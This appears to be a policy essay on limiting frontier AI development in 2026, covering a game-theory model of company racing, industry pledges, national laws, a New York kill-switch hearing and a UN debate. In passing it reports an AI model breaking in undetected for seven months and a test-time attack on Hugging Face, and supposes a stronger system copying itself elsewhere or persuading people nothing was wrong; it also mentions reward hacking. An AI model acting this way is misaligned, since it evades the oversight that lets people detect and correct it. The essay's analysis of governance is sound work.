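Some scepticism applies specifically to extinction. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025), of the American research institute RAND, examined how AI might kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or deliberate changes to the climate. They found that this would be extremely difficult, though they could not rule it out. People live almost everywhere, and they are so numerous that a disease that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 survivors. An AI system would also have to keep itself running without people to maintain it.

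Those who fear extinction answer that a superintelligence could find methods that human analysts have missed, and could then hunt down the survivors. This is possible but hard to test, because one can say the same about any obstacle. The RAND analysis is a good reason to put the chance of extinction well below the chance of losing control. It is much less reassuring about losing control itself, which Coxon called "more likely than not" and which could be permanent even if everybody lived.

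## Who sets limits on AI while companies race

Developers cannot yet guarantee which goals a model ends up with, so somebody has to decide how fast they may build stronger models. As of December 2026, the AI companies mostly decide this themselves. A few laws require them to publish safety plans, report incidents or submit to assessments. Limits on the pace of development are still proposals.

In its 14 September headline, Amar Ujala blamed governments for being unconcerned. Their lack of concern would matter less if companies reliably restrained themselves, but competition makes restraint difficult even for a company that wants it.

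### A race between two companies

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to build their next model fast or slowly, which leaves time for safety work. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number is better for the company.

| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

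If B goes slowly, A gets 3 by going slowly too and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by going slowly and 1 by going fast. So A gains a point by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had gone slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't require either company to be greedy or careless, and a company whose staff fear the outcome faces the same choice.

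A promise to go slowly doesn't help much, since a company still gains a point by breaking it, but a penalty can help. Suppose a regulator fines a company F points for going fast and catches it with probability p. The expected fine is p × F, and going slowly is the better choice when that is more than 1. A fine of 2 points works only if the regulator catches more than half of the offenders. If inspectors catch 90% of them, a fine of 1.2 points is enough, because 0.9 × 1.2 is 1.08. Without a fine, the expected penalty is zero even if inspectors catch every offender.

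Inspection can still work without fines if the companies face the same choice repeatedly, because quick detection makes an agreement much easier to keep. Suppose they choose every quarter, and each goes slowly until it sees the other go fast, then goes fast from then on. A company that cheats gets 4 points a quarter instead of 3 until its rival notices, and 1 point a quarter after that. If the rival notices after one quarter, a company has no reason to cheat as long as it values each quarter at least a third as much as the one before. If the rival takes a year to notice, that threshold rises to about 76%.

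This depends on the companies caring about later quarters. A company that thinks a few months' lead will decide the race has little to lose by cheating now, and recursive self-improvement could make it think so.

The example leaves out a lot. More than two companies are racing, and they are in more than one country, so an agreement that covers all but one may just give that company the lead. Companies can also choose from a range of speeds. The numbers include only the companies' gains and losses, although everyone else shares the danger.

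The 4 points for going fast alone may also be wrong. A company that believes its own rushed model could cause a catastrophe should not count building it first as a victory. If going fast alone is worth only 2 points, a company does best by going slowly whenever its rival does. The remaining problem is trust, because each company needs to see that the other is slowing down.

### Who can compel a company

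The main limits and proposals differ most in whether anyone can enforce them.

| Who | Limit or proposal | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Outside evaluators; support for slower development | Their own promises |
| US government | Security review before release (August); White House accord (September) | Voluntary |
| California | Published safety plans and incident reports | State law |
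| European Union | Risk assessment and incident reports for the most capable models | Law |
| New York City Council | Kill switch | A proposal at the time of the October hearing |
| China | Duties on developers, standards, assessments and outside tests | Partly binding |
| India | AI governance guidelines | Guidance |
| Taiwan | AI Basic Act | Law, but mostly principles for government |
| UN Security Council | Debate on 23 September | None |

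### What the companies promised

Anthropic and OpenAI had both discussed limits on AI before Coxon resigned. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic said in June it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI. The day before Anthropic's statement, OpenAI had argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules.

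Anthropic's proposal depended on the same conditions as the two-company example. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company said all the leading laboratories would have to take part in a pause and have a credible way to show they had slowed down. Anthropic cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not believe Anthropic meant it, and told the magazine he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

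In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, an AFP report in Gulf News, quotes their request to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This wording confirms that Amar Ujala reversed the meaning when it reported that the employees wanted frontier AI sped up.

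Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face.

The three steps of his plan differ in who can carry them out:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Anthropic committed itself to this step alone, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
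- **Limits agreed among companies in democratic countries.** Amodei wrote that some forms of this coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law is the obvious difficulty, since it generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.
- **Coordination with authoritarian governments.** Only governments can do this, and Amodei warned that checking compliance would be hard.

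The only step Anthropic could take alone is to let outsiders watch its work. Limiting the pace of AI development would require its rivals' cooperation and probably a government's.

Musk and Altman backed Amodei the same day, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). AFP reported that Altman said he would have "more to share soon" about outside oversight at OpenAI. By 21 September, SunMedia had told Taiwanese readers that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft also supported giving outside companies access to their systems.

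Anthropic kept its promise on the first step. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that it had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also outlined a law with five elements:

1. companies would have to assess the risks of their models;
2. models would undergo testing and auditing;
3. evaluators would work inside the companies;
4. a speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement;
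5. the law would pace the frontier more generally.

The fourth and fifth would be a real change because the law would then govern the speed of development. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily and hoped to formalize them over time. Until it does, or a legislature acts, Anthropic can still reverse those steps.

Other companies have made less clear commitments. OpenAI and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, joined a voluntary White House accord at the end of September. The blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a section headed "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace", so OpenAI had not abandoned the idea by December. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI responded to the New York City Council's subpoena but was not expected to send anyone to the hearing.

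Amodei thinks competition can also push companies towards safety, which he calls a "race to the top". He tells recruits who joined Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the two-company example, a good reputation adds points for going slowly, and if it adds more than one, a company will slow down whatever its rival does. This is plausible for practices that take little effort, such as publishing a report. A reputation for caution seems less likely to make up for finishing a model six months late, and Amodei accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

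### Washington's changing position

President Trump's first reaction to the calls for a slowdown was hostile. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported on 13 September that Trump said "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns. SunMedia reported that he wanted AI to go "full speed" ahead and called the worries a hoax that helped China.

About two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a safety agreement at the White House on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, an article in India's Free Press Journal. Basu (2026) summed up its terms for Axios in *Trump's AI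 "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

That summary is a little harsh, because the accord also provides for independent audits, which might find problems the company would have missed or kept quiet about. But without penalties, the audits rely on embarrassing the company into changing. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, which would address that weakness if the penalties were large enough.

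The accord's name is confusing. According to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), Trump also issued an executive order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies. The government's term can now cover ordinary AI, whereas Coxon and other researchers use "superintelligence" for systems that do not exist yet. A translator unaware of the order might easily report that Washington had made an agreement about such systems.

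Amar Ujala called Trump "unconcerned", a description that fit him better on 14 September than after he signed the accord. By signing, he accepted that frontier AI needs some oversight, but he left the companies to provide it.

The other federal measure, a security review of advanced models before their release, is also voluntary. The government set it up in early August, but AFP reported in mid-September that its scope was still unclear. The review would come too late to prevent accidents during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which happened in a test. SunMedia described Congress's progress on AI bills as limited.

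California and the European Union have binding rules. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act requires companies offering the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks. But a company can comply with either law and still develop AI as fast as it can, as long as it does the required safety work.

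### New York's kill switch and Coxon's remedies

The New York City Council was considering a kill switch for AI when Coxon testified on 5 October. Its speaker, Julie Menin, hoped his testimony would help members write laws to protect the public, and said whistleblowers deserved to be "protected, rewarded and heard". The city called the hearing the first of its kind in the world, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. Before the hearing, Menin had sought to reassure the industry, telling Gioino (2026), in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*, that the council was not "in any way looking to stifle innovation".

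No report of a vote on the kill switch has turned up. A city can make rules for companies that do business there, but even if the council passed the measure, the city would struggle to control a training run in another state, and state or federal law could override the city's rules.

Jeong reported that Coxon thought a kill switch could help in the short term but was not enough, which is consistent with the rest of his testimony. Somebody has to notice that a system is misbehaving before pressing the switch, and Anthropic took seven months to discover one of the break-ins by its own model. A much stronger system might also copy itself elsewhere first, or persuade people that nothing was wrong. Still, being able to stop present systems quickly is plainly useful.

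His main remedy is to slow the development of frontier models. In September he suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving their capabilities, which goes well beyond anything in the White House accord.

In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, a commentary for Fortune, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not answered the most important question of what people were supposed to do. A friend of Forlini's who covers arts and culture had asked this in a group chat. Forlini found the resignation post vague because it did not identify a project to shut down, include emails or screenshots showing leaders ignoring a warning, or propose a law. Forlini argued that the post would probably cause more anxiety than change.

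The complaint about evidence is fair. Coxon said that executives were frightened in private and that companies were behaving irresponsibly, but he gave outsiders little to check. He may have had reasons, since a former employee who publishes internal emails risks being sued. The incidents that the companies disclosed themselves are better evidence for some of what he said.

Forlini's complaint about remedies is weaker. Coxon's proposed temporary ban on improving capabilities is a course of action, and a government would probably have to pass a law to impose it. He did not explain how an inspector would measure a model's capabilities, how long the ban would last, or what would happen if another country refused to join. But a researcher can be right about a danger without being able to draft the regulations to address it. Amodei's November outline is more detailed, and he has a company's policy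 staff to help him write it.

### China, India and Taiwan

SunMedia contrasted Washington's approach with China's, which it said uses developers' duties, national standards, safety assessments and outside testing. Some of this is binding, including China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which apply to services offered to the public and mostly regulate what those services produce. The measures do not cover a model that a company is still developing and has not offered to anyone, yet the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing. China has more rules for developers than the US federal government does, but it is not necessarily better protected against a loss of control.

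India and Taiwan, where Amar Ujala and NOWnews have their readers, have both taken a position on AI. India's electronics and IT ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. The guidelines list loss of control as a risk and recommend human oversight and other safeguards, so the Indian government had at least acknowledged the problem ten months before Amar Ujala's headline called governments unconcerned. But the guidelines rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures, and they give nobody the power to stop a company.

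Taiwan's legislature passed its AI Basic Act in December 2025. In Taiwan, a basic act (基本法) sets out principles and directs ministries to write or revise more detailed rules. This one includes human autonomy and safety among its principles and makes the digital ministry responsible for developing a framework for classifying risks. The principle of human autonomy comes closest to Coxon's concern, but it does not specify what developers must do if they cannot correct a model.

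Even with a stronger law, neither India's government nor Taiwan's could do much to slow American research. Conditions for selling AI in a market as big as India's would have some influence, but they apply to finished products, and a model could cause harm before it went on sale in either country.

### The debate at the Security Council

On 23 September the UN Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI and international security. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, identified three threats that needed international cooperation: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control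 risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he also called for frontier AI to be licensed.

Licensing would be a much stronger limit than an audit, because a company would have to satisfy the authority before going ahead, whereas an auditor may only find the problem afterwards. But people are also more likely to suspect that licensing rules protect big companies from new ones.

Altman told the meeting that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Applied strictly, this standard might stop some current work, since developers cannot guarantee a model's goals. Its effect depends largely on how much evidence counts as strong and who decides. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and building ways for states to verify what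 frontier models can do.

The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that the United States rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared global governance. The UN Security Council can pass resolutions that bind countries, but either government can veto them, so a binding limit would need the consent of both.

The Hindi newspaper Dainik Jagran reported that leading AI makers had said at the meeting, in effect, that they had built AI but the danger of it getting out of control kept growing. This summarized their fears fairly, but the paragraph did not mention that the two most powerful governments in AI disagreed about what to do.

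### The case against slowing down

One objection to delaying AI is that more people would die of disease. Amodei, who believes AI could soon cure most major diseases, wrote that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, a year's delay would mean that many people die of diseases doctors could otherwise have treated. People who want a slowdown should admit that this is a serious harm. They reply that a delay postpones the benefits for a limited time, while a permanent loss of control could end them for everybody. That reply works only if the extra time lowers the risk.

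When researchers called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning strong ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks current models are a "gold mine" for this research, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's researchers have found ways to stop reward hacking from spreading into other behaviour, which is some evidence for his view. Nobody knows whether what works on these models will also work on a superintelligence.

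He still rejects a full pause. In November he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. This objection also has the most influence in Washington. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the danger may remain and the United States may also lose its lead. The conservative Washington Free Beacon responded to Amodei's September essay with an editorial, *Hey Dario* (2026), that called him "the most annoying CEO in the country".

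The strength of this objection depends on the size of the American lead. If the lead is nine months, American companies could take up to nine extra months in total without falling behind. But Amodei wants an extra year or two, so either China would have to slow down as well or American companies would have to widen their lead. He favours trying both, by seeking coordination with China while keeping American export controls on advanced technology.

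The two halves of that policy hinder each other. SunMedia reported that Chinese state media accused Amodei of pursuing a "Cold War strategy" to preserve an American monopoly. Whether or not the accusation is fair, a government is less likely to let inspectors into its laboratories if it thinks the agreement is meant to keep it behind.

A better reply to the objection is that China would not benefit from building a system it could not control either. If both governments believe this, each has a reason to go slowly as long as the other does, and each needs a way to check that the other is doing so. China's call for shared governance is mild evidence that it would talk, though a speech does not commit it to anything and "shared governance" might not include inspectors. This reply will not persuade people who think the danger is exaggerated, because they will see only the lead that America might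 lose.

In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is a small practical start that could help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not let either of them check how fast the other's companies are developing AI.
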